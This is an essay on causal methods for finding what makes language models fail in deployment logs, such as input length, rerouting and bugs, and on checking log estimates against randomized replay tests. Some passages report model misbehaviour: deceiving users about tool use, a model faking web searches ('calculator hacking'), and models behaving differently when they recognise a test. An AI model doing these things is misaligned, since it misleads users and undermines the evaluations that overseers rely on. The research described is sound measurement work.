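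Some rerouting depends on users' choices or on the task itself. When an outside provider's errors disrupted requests to GPT-5.3-Codex on 20 July, GitHub (2026) rerouted traffic automatically and advised users to pick another model. The automatic changes may have been unrelated to the task, but users with urgent or demanding work were probably more likely to switch by hand. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers reroute high-risk cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. An unadjusted comparison of the two models' failure rates would therefore confound the effect of the model with the effect of the kind of request.

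### Either side of a threshold

Even a rule that depends on the task can help if it has a sharp cut-off. If a classifier reroutes every request with a risk score above 0.8, requests that score 0.79 and 0.81 should be nearly alike. A regression discontinuity design fits the failure rate separately on each side of the cut-off and measures the jump between them:

effect at the cut-off = failure rate just above − failure rate just below

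Between 26 March and 10 April 2026, Claude Code had a one-hour cut-off that could serve as a natural experiment. To save computing costs, Anthropic meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it again on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. An analyst could take sessions at their first pause of 55 to 65 minutes, leave out those with an earlier, longer pause, and compare later failures on either side of the hour. Users had no reason to come back after 59 minutes instead of 61. As a check, data from before 26 March should show no jump at the cut-off.

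The jump would understate the harm, because an unrelated change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The analyst could correct for this by dividing the jump in failures by the jump in the share of sessions that lost their reasoning, as in the instrumental-variables formula. The estimate would apply only to pauses of about an hour.

Comparing requests just above and just below a limit fails if users or software adjust their inputs to stay on one side. Suppose requests above 100,000 tokens go to a different configuration that raises the failure rate from 14% to 17%. Some applications avoid it by cutting documents to just under the limit, which removes evidence needed for the task. If the range just below the limit contains 1,000 ordinary requests and 600 truncated ones, and 30% of the truncated ones fail, the failure rate there is 20%. The harmful configuration then appears to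 prevent 3 failures per 100 requests. Counting requests would reveal the problem if there were only 1,000 in the range just above the limit, compared with 1,600 just below it.

Thresholds that a run reaches through its own activity are harder to use as natural experiments. Codex summarizes a conversation that has nearly filled the context window, then continues from the summary. Tibo reports that performance in evaluations got worse as the number of summaries in a session increased. Comparing sessions in the logs would mix this effect with the effects of whatever made some sessions longer. OpenAI also added a warning that encourages users to start new conversations, so whether a session continues after a summary depends partly on the user.

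### Regions and platforms

An event that affects one group but not another allows a difference-in-differences comparison:

effect = (after − before in the affected group) − (after − before in the unaffected group)

A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change in failure rate in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. This removes stable differences between the groups and any change they share. It assumes that without the event, both groups' failure rates would have changed by the same amount.

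Another of Anthropic's 2025 bugs occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. It affected Opus 4.1 on Anthropic's own API from 25 to 28 August but not on other companies' platforms. Suppose the failure rate rose from 10% to 14% on the API and from 9% to 10% on Bedrock. The estimated effect would be 4 − 1 = 3 percentage points. Opus 4.1 suits this comparison better than Sonnet 4, which the misrouting also affected. The estimate assumes that, without the bug, failure rates would have changed by the same amount on both platforms. It would be wrong if API customers happened to start harder projects that week. Similar trends on the two platforms in earlier weeks would make the assumption more plausible but would not prove it.

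The groups must also differ only in the event of interest. Dubey's *Seer fixes Seer* describes an outage at the software-monitoring company Sentry on 21 February 2026, when 80–90% of requests for AI-written issue summaries failed in its EU deployment. Sentry's software temporarily stopped using any cloud region that produced six failures within a short period. The US version exempted regions where Sentry had paid for reserved capacity, but the EU version did not, so it blocked the reserved region, overloaded the others and then blocked those too.

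Comparing the EU with the US would not isolate the effect of the missing exemption, because the original fault at Google Cloud was in several EU regions. The comparison would combine that fault with Sentry's own error. Calls to the reserved region are better evidence. Most of them still succeeded during the incident, which suggests that the missing exemption caused most of the damage.

Other AI providers may also make poor comparison groups. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026. Many companies also use software that moves requests to another provider when the first one fails, so an outage at one provider can change the tasks that another receives.

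### Google's comparison of users within a release

A developer who releases a model to everyone at once has no unaffected group to compare against. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026), a paper from Google, proposes comparing people who use the same release for different tasks. If coding quality improves more than creative writing, people who mainly write code should see a larger improvement. The method uses this difference to estimate how quality affects engagement, such as how many days a week someone uses the product.

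Tribbia first calculates what share of each user's activity fell into each task category over seven weeks, then keeps those shares fixed. The user's experienced quality is

Q = sum over categories of (user's share × quality score of the current version)

The next step subtracts the version's average Q. A regression then relates engagement to this difference, controlling for version, week, subscription type and earlier engagement. The version controls account for anything that affects all users at a launch, such as publicity. Fixing the shares stops the measure from changing when users code more because the coding model improved.

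Tribbia tested the method on synthetic data covering 100,000 users, 26 weeks and three versions, and fitted the regression to a sample of 2,000 users. The true effect on active days was 1.0 in log-odds.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Within-version comparison | 0.87 |
| Each user compared with themselves | 0.69 |
| No controls for version | 0.63 |
| Current usage shares instead of fixed ones | 0.62 |

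The within-version estimate dropped to 0.79 when the usage shares were calculated from three weeks of earlier usage instead of seven, because the shares were noisier. Tribbia corrected a similar estimate of 0.876 for this noise by dividing it by 0.861, the correlation between usage shares in different periods, and got 1.017. But the same correction made the estimates for two other outcomes worse, including session length, where it moved the estimate from 0.396 to 0.459 when the true effect was 0.4. Tribbia warns against applying the correction blindly, but an analyst with real data would not know the true effect and so could not tell when the correction had made an estimate worse.

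The method also relies less on uneven improvement than its description suggests. In the synthetic data, the coding score rose from 3.50 to 4.41 and the creative writing score from 2.79 to 3.77. These gains are almost equal, so people who mainly code get higher quality throughout but not a larger improvement. The main estimate comes largely from comparing coders with writers, and would exist even if every capability improved equally. If programmers use AI more regularly because of their jobs, the estimate could include that difference as an effect of quality.

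Tribbia acknowledges that the design requires task mix to be unrelated to other causes of engagement. Synthetic data can't show whether this holds for real users. One of Tribbia's checks looked for an effect of the next version's quality before that version was released, but the quality of the next and current versions had a correlation of 0.97, so the check could not distinguish their effects. Comparing changes within each user over time would remove stable differences between coders and writers, but it requires releases that improve some tasks more than others. Even then, someone analyzing failures would learn about the model's overall quality rather than about one condition.

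### Before and after a known date

An interrupted time series uses one group's history to predict what would have happened without an event. In its simplest form, it is

failure rate on day t = a + b × t + c × (after the event)

where b is the existing trend, the last term is 1 from the event onwards and 0 before it, and c is the jump. The main danger is that something else changed at about the same time.

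Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March 2026 and restored it on 7 April after complaints. The reversal is useful because an unrelated trend is unlikely to change direction on both dates. But a bug that deleted Claude's reasoning was active from 26 March until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. The three weeks after the first change are free of that bug. The effect of the restoration is harder to isolate, because the bug was active before it and for three days afterward.

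Analysts can test the method on dates when they expect no effect. Zhang and Esposito use three public model launches by Zara's vendor as placebo dates, because the firm did not switch to the new models on those days. A jump on these dates would suggest that ordinary variation can look like an effect under this method. The test is imperfect because a vendor can change a model without renaming it.

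When the set of tasks is fixed, a change in outputs can't be due to users bringing different requests. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to rate the same 40 US presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms twice a day for 30 days. On 27 September, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface, and the ratings of presidential actions changed immediately.

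| Mistral's ratings of presidential actions | 13–26 September | 27 September–12 October |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from a neutral score (maximum 5) | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Average confidence (maximum 5) | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Average comment length, in characters | 30.8 | 89.5 |
| Average difference between two runs on one day | 0.66 | 0.46 |

Confidence was lower on every day after the change than on any day before it. Mistral had merged two products and didn't say which model was behind the new version, so the comparison shows the effect of the whole migration. The news probably doesn't explain the drop, because the actions were at least eight months old and the other chatbots, which received the same prompts, did not shift in the same way. The ratings have no correct answers, so measuring whether Mistral failed more or less often would take fixed tasks with known answers.

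Vasilyev also found shifts with no announced cause. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote comments about 16% longer on six days when it gave a different training cutoff date. Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral ratings on five days in the week before Opus 5.5 came out, and returned to normal on the release date. Vasilyev picked out those five days by looking at the ratings, so a simple significance test would be misleading, because any noisy series has some unusual days. Vasilyev therefore compared all the days before the release with all the days from it onwards, and 11 of 12 measures still differed at the 5% level.

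Public incident notices can provide a date that does not depend on the outcome data, but they often provide little else. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) initially listed three affected API services without giving a cause. An operator could use the notice to estimate how much failures rose, but not to determine what caused the increase.

### Randomizing a small share of requests

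Developers can create an experiment without waiting for a fault by letting chance decide a small share of routing decisions and logging the probability of each option. Suppose a router normally picks one of two settings, but a coin flip decides 5% of the time. The router's preferred setting then has a probability of 97.5% and the other 2.5%. These are the exact propensity scores, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate them from the log.

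The probability that a request gets a new setting matters because it often varies between users. In this example, an operator tries a new setting on 2% of business requests and 10% of personal ones, and the setting has no effect.

| Requests | Total | Failure rate | Given the new setting | Failures with new setting | Failures with old setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 10,000 | 20% | 200 | 40 | 1,960 |
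| Personal | 10,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 450 |

Without weights, the failure rate is 7.5% with the new setting and 12.8% with the old one, so the new setting seems to prevent failures. Inverse-probability weighting removes this false benefit without any measure of difficulty. It divides each failure count by the probability of being assigned that setting, which gives 40/0.02 + 50/0.10 = 2,500 failures per 20,000 requests for the new setting and 1,960/0.98 + 450/0.90 = 2,500 for the old one.

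The log should record which options were available, the probability of choosing each, which one the router chose and which one handled the request, since an outage may override the choice. If the router keeps each conversation on the same option, the operator should randomize whole conversations. The operator can avoid the problem with model updates by changing one condition at a time, such as access to a search tool, while keeping the model the same.

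Randomizing only a small share of requests limits precision. If a coin flip decides 5% of 100,000 requests, each setting gets about 2,500 of them. With failure rates near 12%, the difference between the settings has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, barely enough to detect an effect of 2 points. The small share also limits harm to users, because only the requests that chance moves away from the router's choice get an option the router ranks lower. Tribbia notes that companies often reject the alternative, which is to keep a group of users on an old model for a long time. Some requests should never be randomized, such as high-risk cybersecurity requests that a safety rule sends to a weaker model. The operator can record a probability of zero for the excluded option, and the estimate will not cover those requests.

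## When do estimates from logs agree or clash with randomized tests?

Randomizing live requests may give some users a worse option. Developers can avoid this by replaying logged requests with the model or a condition changed. If they set the condition at random and keep the task fixed, the replay is a randomized perturbation test, and they can check an estimate from the log against its result.

### A like-for-like comparison

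Suppose an operator wants to know how many failures shortening long inputs would prevent. A fair comparison between a log estimate and a test takes five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the requests that the log estimate covers, which here are the long ones.
2. Write a short version of each request that sets the same task.
3. Pick one version of each request at random and run it with the original model version, settings and tools.
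4. Judge the outputs by the procedure that labelled failures in the log, giving the judge the same reference material for both versions.
5. Subtract the short versions' failure rate from the long versions', and compare the result with the log estimate.

In the running example, a randomized test would show the long versions failing 17.2% of the time and the short ones 15.2%. This 2-point difference is the right answer, and getting it requires no measure of difficulty. Matching the same requests on a difficulty label that is right 80% of the time gave a difference of about 7.9 points.

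With a sample of 1,000 requests, the margin of error would be about 4.6 points. Running both versions of every request would cut it to 3.2. Running each version ten times per request would cut it to about 1, but would take 20,000 runs.

The test can also measure the confounding in the log estimate. Shortened versions of long requests fail 15.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for requests that were short from the start, which is the 8-point baseline gap. Weighting the originally short requests to the same mix of difficulty labels raises their failure rate to 9.3%. The remaining 5.9-point gap is the confounding that adjusting for the labels did not remove.

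Replay also helps with selection bias. In the earlier example where users withheld long, unfamiliar tasks, adjusting the log for difficulty gave −4.5 points. Replaying the logged long requests in shortened form would give the correct 2 points, because the test compares two versions of the same requests. But replay can't estimate the effect on tasks that users never submitted.

We have not yet found a study that makes this whole comparison for an input condition. Existing experiments cover parts of it, most often for input length.

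### Does length itself cause failures?

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* reports performance drops of 13.9% to 85% on short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge when irrelevant text was placed between the evidence and the question. The researchers asked the models to recite each problem word for word to check that they could still find the evidence. Llama-3.1-8B did this for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

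The researchers then replaced the padding text with blank spaces to make it less distracting. In another test, they masked the padding so that two small open models could not attend to it, though it still increased the distance between the evidence and the question. Accuracy still fell on every task, by at least 7.9 points with 30,000 masked tokens. Larger commercial models mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0's rose by about 6 points on the mathematics.

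In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) separated the effect of length from that of the amount of work. They gave models between 2 and 2,000 items in one prompt and asked for a combined answer, such as the number of positive film reviews. They used only items that every model could handle alone, so larger batches did not contain harder items. All 16 models did noticeably worse above 200 items, and none succeeded more than 20% of the time at 2,000.

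Chen and colleagues found that success correlated at −0.37 with prompt length and −0.61 with the number of items. Among prompts with the same number of items, the correlation with length was only between −0.05 and 0.12. They also added irrelevant sentences to each item, raising its average length from 136 to 326 tokens, and success rates barely changed. An analyst who had recorded only prompt length would have blamed length for failures that came mostly from the number of items.

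The number of items is a confounder if the operator plans to delete irrelevant text, but reducing it is part of the change if the operator plans to send 50 reviews at a time instead of 1,000. Smaller batches may not help if the task requires an exact total. If each of 20 batches had a 90% chance of a correct count, all 20 would be correct 12% of the time.

The amount of padding probably doesn't explain why these two studies differ. With 100 items, Chen and colleagues added about 19,000 tokens, within the first study's range. But their padding began and ended with a label marking it as irrelevant, which may have made it easier to ignore. They also tested newer models on different tasks. Neither study used the kind of attachments people send in practice, where relevant and irrelevant material may look alike.

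In *Reasoning Shift*, long extracts from Shakespeare's plays lowered accuracy much more for some models than for others. On olympiad mathematics, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0% for gpt-oss-120b but only from 82.8% to 80.3% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On a science benchmark, gpt-oss-120b lost about 21 points and Gemini lost none. An operator therefore can't assume that the effect of length measured on one model applies to another.

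In the same study, the researchers tested whether padding makes models stop reasoning sooner. They removed the last 64 tokens from pieces of reasoning by Qwen3-32B and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases with no padding in the prompt and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of padding. The reasoning before the cut was identical in both conditions, so the padding caused the difference.

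Shorter reasoning may explain only part of the lost accuracy. After extra training on prompts with irrelevant text, a small Olmo model reasoned at nearly its normal length even when researchers padded its prompts. Padding still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the training, a difference small enough to be chance.

Padding hurt performance mainly on medium and hard problems in *Reasoning Shift*, but other tasks can show a different pattern. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested whether models could report a variable's current value after earlier values had become outdated. As prompts got longer, accuracy fell from 91% to 70% with two updates and from 51% to 38% with eight, so the easier version lost more points. Because results differ between tasks, and Cabrera and colleagues studied still other problems and models, it is hard to say whether experiments confirm the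 association they found between longer problems and more failures.

### Giving a task all at once or in pieces

Researchers can also change the form of a conversation while keeping the task fixed. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete instructions into small pieces. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. The study covered 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations.

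Laban and colleagues report a fall from 90% with the full instruction to 65% over several turns. They also report an average drop of 39% relative to the full-instruction scores. A fall from 90% to 65% is a relative drop of only 28%, so the two figures must be averages over different sets of results.

In a control test, the models got all the pieces of the request as a list in one message. They kept 95.1% of their original performance, so little of the drop came from the new wording or from information lost when the request was split. The models often guessed at missing details early in the conversation, then relied on those guesses after the user had supplied the real ones. Repeating every requirement in a final message recovered only part of the drop.

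Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in each form. Scores near the top of the range fell by about 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. A log usually contains only one run of each request, so you can't tell from it whether a task always gives a mediocre result or sometimes goes badly wrong.

The similar figures from *MonitrLLM*'s field data and Laban and colleagues' simulation are weak evidence that the field data measure a causal effect. In *MonitrLLM*, conversations with follow-ups failed 18 points more often than single exchanges, and Laban and colleagues report a loss of 25 points in their summary. But their simulated user always held back part of the task, whereas many real users probably wrote again because the first answer was poor. Either behavior could explain why failed conversations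 in *MonitrLLM* averaged 6.1 user messages, compared with 3.1 in successful ones. The two studies also used different tasks and definitions of failure.

A closer comparison would start with logged conversations in which users added requirements over several turns. The investigator would combine each conversation's requirements into one request, run it, and rerun the original conversation. This works best when the later messages don't depend on the model's replies, because a message like "Use the second option" makes no sense if the new reply offers only one.

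Laban and colleagues call their experiment a stress test and believe it understates the problem in real conversations, though that isn't certain. Real users may give up or leave out a requirement, but they may also notice a wrong guess and correct it, which the simulated user was not designed to do.

### OpenAI's replay of real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used replay to predict how OpenAI's new models would behave after release. The researchers kept each conversation up to and including a user's message, then had the new model write the next response. An automated grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

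Across 60 combinations of deployment and type of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some types are much more common than others and tend to stay that way, which raises the correlation. Predictions that assumed GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model were about as good overall. Replay was more useful when behaviour changed. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time.

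Replay's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues divided such errors into two parts. Let A be GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rate when it replays conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, B its rate when it replays conversations from its own deployment, and C its actual rate in use. Then

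A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

The ratio A/B measures the effect of users bringing different conversations, and B/C measures the effect of differences between the replay system and the real one. Most of the largest errors came from the replay system. With a perfect replay system, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference in how the two systems generated responses, which they say they have since fixed.

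This study changed the model rather than an input condition, so it does not show how well a log estimate for length would match a test. But an investigator making that comparison should use the study's check, which is to rerun some logged requests without changing anything. If the long requests in the running example then failed 12% of the time instead of 17.2%, the replay system, the model or the judge must have changed.

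Errors in replay may also affect one condition more than another. For example, a replay system that can't reopen attached files would handle requests with long documents worst. For technical reasons, Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attachments, so their results give little evidence about such requests.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that may have changed. For about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original run, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. When a model was shown a real and a simulated run and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without any of this help for the simulator, the rate was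 11.6%. Realistic responses can still be wrong. For example, a simulated test report might show a pass when the real code would have failed.

### Unwanted changes in rewritten text

An investigator who wanted to change a condition in thousands of requests would probably have a language model rewrite them, but the model may change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a correction for this problem in a study of reward models, which score responses and help developers train other models. The study examined whether a feature such as length raises the score or merely tends to occur in responses that score well for other reasons.

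In one experiment, researchers added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect the score, but a simple comparison of the two groups made starting with a vowel appear to lower it. Having GPT-4o rewrite each review to change its first letter did not solve the problem, because GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after it was rewritten to start with a consonant.

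The solution was to rewrite the review again so that it once more began with a vowel. Both rewritten versions had correct spelling, so the difference between their scores no longer included the effect of the errors. For that review the difference was zero. The general formula is

effect = score of text rewritten twice − score of text rewritten once

for texts that originally had the feature, with the order reversed for the others. The estimate stayed near zero however many typing errors the researchers added.

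*RATE* also compared crude and rewrite-based estimates for several leading reward models, using the same texts. The crude estimates of the effect of length were much larger, and Reber and colleagues conclude that the models' supposed preference for long responses may be mainly an artefact. The comparison is close to like-for-like, except that the outcome is a score rather than a failure and the condition is a property of the response rather than the request.

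Double rewriting could give the wrong answer to an operator who wants to know how many failures a rewriting tool would prevent. Suppose the tool also makes requests clearer, which lowers the failure rate by 3 points at either length. In the running example, long requests would fail 17.2% of the time in their original form, 12.2% after shortening and 14.2% after the tool lengthened them again. Double rewriting compares the last two rates and gives the 2-point effect of length. But an operator who used the tool to shorten every long request would prevent 5 failures per 100, because the clearer wording would also prevent failures.

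The tool might instead lose evidence when it shortens a document, adding 4 percentage points to the failure rate. A second rewrite can't restore the missing evidence, so the loss would raise the failure rate of both rewritten versions equally, and the estimate would again be 2 points. Including the benefit of clearer wording, the operator would prevent only 1 failure per 100 requests.

Reber and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and those changes' effect on the score adds to the feature's effect. The first assumption may well be false for rewrites that change length, because shortening and lengthening are such different tasks.

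### Why the two estimates may clash

An apparent clash may be due to chance. A test result of 2 points with a margin of error of 3.2 conflicts with a precise log estimate of 7.9 but not with one of 5. Once the investigator has ruled out chance and faults in the replay system, five explanations remain.

| Reason for a clash | How to check |
|---|---|
| Confounding in the log | Run all requests in short form and see whether the originally long ones still fail more often |
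| Different estimands | Recalculate both estimates for the same requests and the same change |
| Unnatural perturbations | Make the change in several ways and see whether the effect stays the same |
| Effects that depend on difficulty | Estimate the effect separately for easy and hard tasks |
| Users who adapt | Randomize the change among live users and follow their later requests |

Two correct estimates can differ because they cover different requests. Suppose a log has the same mix of tasks as the running example, but length adds 4 points to the failure rate of hard tasks and does not affect easy ones. The average effect is 2.8 points for long requests, 70% of which are hard, and 0.8 points for short requests, 20% of which are hard. A log estimate for long requests will therefore be larger than the result of a test that pads short ones. Estimating the effect at each difficulty level and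 applying the same mix of tasks to both would remove the difference.

The investigator should use separate runs to sort tasks by difficulty. Otherwise, a task that succeeded by chance in its short form would be classed as easy, and length would then seem to hurt performance on it. *Reasoning Shift* sorted problems by their accuracy without padding, which would tend to exaggerate the harm on easy problems. This error is therefore unlikely to explain its finding that padding mainly hurt performance on harder ones.

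Estimates can also measure the effects of different changes to the same requests, such as two ways of shortening them. *Compared to What?* (2026) suggests defining the change more narrowly, showing that its effect is stable across versions, or finding conditions under which an average over versions is meaningful. An operator with a specific shortening tool can define the change as using that tool and test it.

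Athey and colleagues point out that a system prompt instruction to be friendly makes responses friendlier on average, but not in every case. A test of the instruction therefore doesn't directly measure the effect of friendliness on each request.

Artificial changes may also alter a model's behaviour by making a request look like a test. In Williams and colleagues' study, a detector labelled at least 98.9% of runs from each group of standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A question followed by thousands of blank spaces would probably be easy to recognise as a test too. This matters more for misconduct, which a model might avoid when it recognises a test, than for arithmetic mistakes. Rewriting requests without changing their length can show how much the rewriting alone affects failures.

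Replaying logged requests can't show how users would respond to a change in the system. Suppose an operator caps input length and users react by splitting each long request into two parts. If each part independently fails 10% of the time, the failure rate per request drops from 17.2% to 10%. But users who need both parts are slightly worse off, because at least one part fails in 19% of tasks. An experiment with live users would reveal this only if the operator measured failures per task and followed users long enough for their habits to change.

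Simulated users are a doubtful substitute for real ones. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that experiments with them resemble observational studies, because a model may fill in a person's unstated background after seeing the intervention. For example, a model might simulate a less demanding customer when told that the customer faces a strict length limit than when told that there is no limit. The two groups would then differ in more than the limit, even though the investigator used the same description of the user for both.

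### When agreement is accidental

A log estimate and a randomized test can agree because both are wrong by the same amount. Suppose length adds 2 percentage points to the failure rate, but hidden difficulty raises the adjusted log estimate to 5. A test that pads requests with confusing text might also give 5, because that text does more harm than the material in real documents. The operator would then expect shortening 100 long requests to prevent 5 failures, but it would prevent only 2.

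Replay errors can cancel each other. If changes in what users ask doubled a predicted rate and a fault in the replay system halved it, the prediction would be correct. Williams and colleagues found errors in opposite directions that partly cancelled. An investigator who checked only the final prediction could miss both errors, and the next prediction could be badly wrong if one of them disappeared.

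Comparing the two estimates within smaller groups is a good way to look for such accidents. Confounding and artificial padding are unlikely to cancel to the same extent across easy and hard tasks, law and programming, or different models. The failure rates themselves should also match, not just the differences between them. If the log shows failure rates of 17% for long inputs and 12% for short ones, while the test shows 9% and 4%, both estimates of the effect are 5 percentage points, but the investigator still has to explain why the test produced so many fewer failures.

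## How far should an adjusted estimate be trusted without an experiment?

Most estimates from deployment logs will never have a randomized experiment to compare them with. Researchers in economics, advertising and medicine have often had both an adjusted estimate and an experiment, and their results give some idea of how well adjustment works.

### The record in other fields

The best-known comparison of adjusted and experimental estimates uses the National Supported Work programme, which gave up to a year of training to Americans with very poor job prospects. The organisers assigned people at random, and the programme raised the 1978 earnings of the men in the economist Robert LaLonde's sample by $886. In 1986 LaLonde replaced the randomized control group with men from two national surveys. His regressions then often showed large earnings losses instead of a gain, as Imbens and Xu (2024)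 recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. The men in the two surveys had earned on average about $14,000 and $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the participants.

Dehejia and Wahba later studied a subset of men for whom they also had 1974 earnings. The experimental benchmark for this group was $1,794, and their propensity-score estimates came close to it. Imbens and Xu repeated the comparison with newer methods. With one survey as the comparison group, the unadjusted difference was −$8,497, but every adjusted estimate was positive and several were near the benchmark. With the other survey, adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. Keeping only comparable men made the methods agree better with one another, but all their estimates were negative, while the experimental benchmark for that group was $306. The margins of error were too wide to show that the estimates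 were inconsistent with the benchmark.

Imbens and Xu suspect that the success with the first survey was an exception. Even with that survey, the estimates for particular kinds of men were poor. They ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, while estimates from the experiment ranged from −$236 to $3,817. An analyst could likewise get the average effect of input length right and still be wrong about which tasks it affects most.

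Adjusted estimates did worse in advertising. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) examined 15 experiments at Facebook. In half of them, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three, whichever method the researchers used. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 experiments with over 5,000 recorded features per user. Each experiment withheld an advert from a random control group. For the adjusted estimates, the researchers ignored that group and compared people who saw the advert with eligible people who didn't.

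The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which an advert raised the rate of an action among those who saw it. Double machine learning here is a doubly robust method with cross-fitting.

| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity-score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
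| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning usually came closer to the experiment than the crude comparison did, but it still differed significantly in 75% of 1,673 comparisons. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. An auction decides which advert each person sees, and Facebook did not keep a full record of what went into each auction.

Medical researchers have had more success. In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, a team tried to reproduce the results of 32 randomized drug trials using US insurance claims data, copying each trial's design as closely as the data allowed. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, report a correlation of 0.82 between the original and reproduced results. They also reviewed 106 pairs of trials and reproductions and found a correlation of 0.58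 overall, and 0.83 for the 62 pairs with the closest match in design. The two results were statistically compatible in 87% of those 62 pairs, compared with 68% of the rest.

Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized Emulations*, analysed 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. Three features of the trials explained most of the disagreement beyond chance:

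- Treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims don't record it.
- Patients had to stop an existing medicine when they entered the trial.
- The drug took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often stopped taking it early.

In each case, the trial and the claims study addressed slightly different questions. But Heyard and colleagues chose these three features from ten after seeing the results, so the explanation may partly reflect chance.

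### What carries over to deployment logs

An adjusted estimate seems more likely to match an experiment's result when the groups being compared come from the same population, both studies measure the same outcome, and researchers know a lot about people beforehand. The Facebook studies had all of these advantages, but their adjusted estimates still did not match the experimental results because the data did not capture why one person saw an advert and another did not.

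Estimates for input length are probably closer to the Facebook case than to the drug trials. Long and short requests can come from the same product and go to the same judge, but the log rarely records why a user attached a whole document. Earlier outcomes are also less useful than they are for job training, where a worker's past earnings are a good predictor of future earnings. A user's past failures are a poor predictor of how difficult a new task will be.

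An operator can trust an adjusted estimate more when a router sets the condition and the log contains everything the router used. Comparing two search tools that people choose for similar questions is also safer than comparing search with no search. In 75 of the 106 medical pairs, both studies compared a treatment with another active treatment, so the two groups of patients were less likely to differ in how ill they were.

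Adjusted estimates of small effects also deserve less trust, because adjustment can remove most of a large bias and still leave an error bigger than the effect. This happened in estimates of advertising's effect on purchases.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis can't show whether a hidden confounder exists, but it can show how strong one would have to be to change a conclusion. The E-value, which the epidemiologists VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, does this for a risk ratio RR, the failure rate with the condition divided by the rate without it. For a ratio above 1,

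E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio of 1.5, the E-value is 2.37. A hidden confounder could explain the whole ratio if it were 2.37 times as common among requests with the condition and made failure 2.37 times as likely. A confounder that made failure 5 times as likely would have to be only 1.7 times as common. If the ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it before calculating the E-value. The analyst should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest 1, to allow for chance.

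The E-value comes from a more informative formula, the bounding factor, which gives the most by which a confounder could inflate a risk ratio:

bounding factor = a × b / (a + b − 1)

Here a is the confounder's prevalence among requests with the condition divided by its prevalence among requests without it, and b is the largest factor by which the confounder multiplies the failure rate. In the running example, 70% of long requests and 20% of short ones are hard, so a is 3.5. Hard requests fail up to 5 times as often as easy ones (20% against 4% for short requests), so b is 5. Difficulty could therefore inflate the ratio by a factor of up to 3.5 × 5 / (3.5 + 5 − 1) = 2.33, which would account for nearly all of the crude ratio of 17.2/7.2 = 2.39.

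Dividing 2.39 by 2.33 leaves a ratio of only 1.02, but this worst case would require every long request to be hard. With the actual mix of requests, difficulty inflates the ratio by a factor of 15.2/7.2 = 2.11, which leaves the true ratio of 1.13 for long requests.

A high E-value can mislead without such a comparison. The next table gives the E-values for three estimates from the running example. The adjusted estimates are standardized to all requests in the log.

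| Estimate | Risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Crude | 2.39 | 4.2 |
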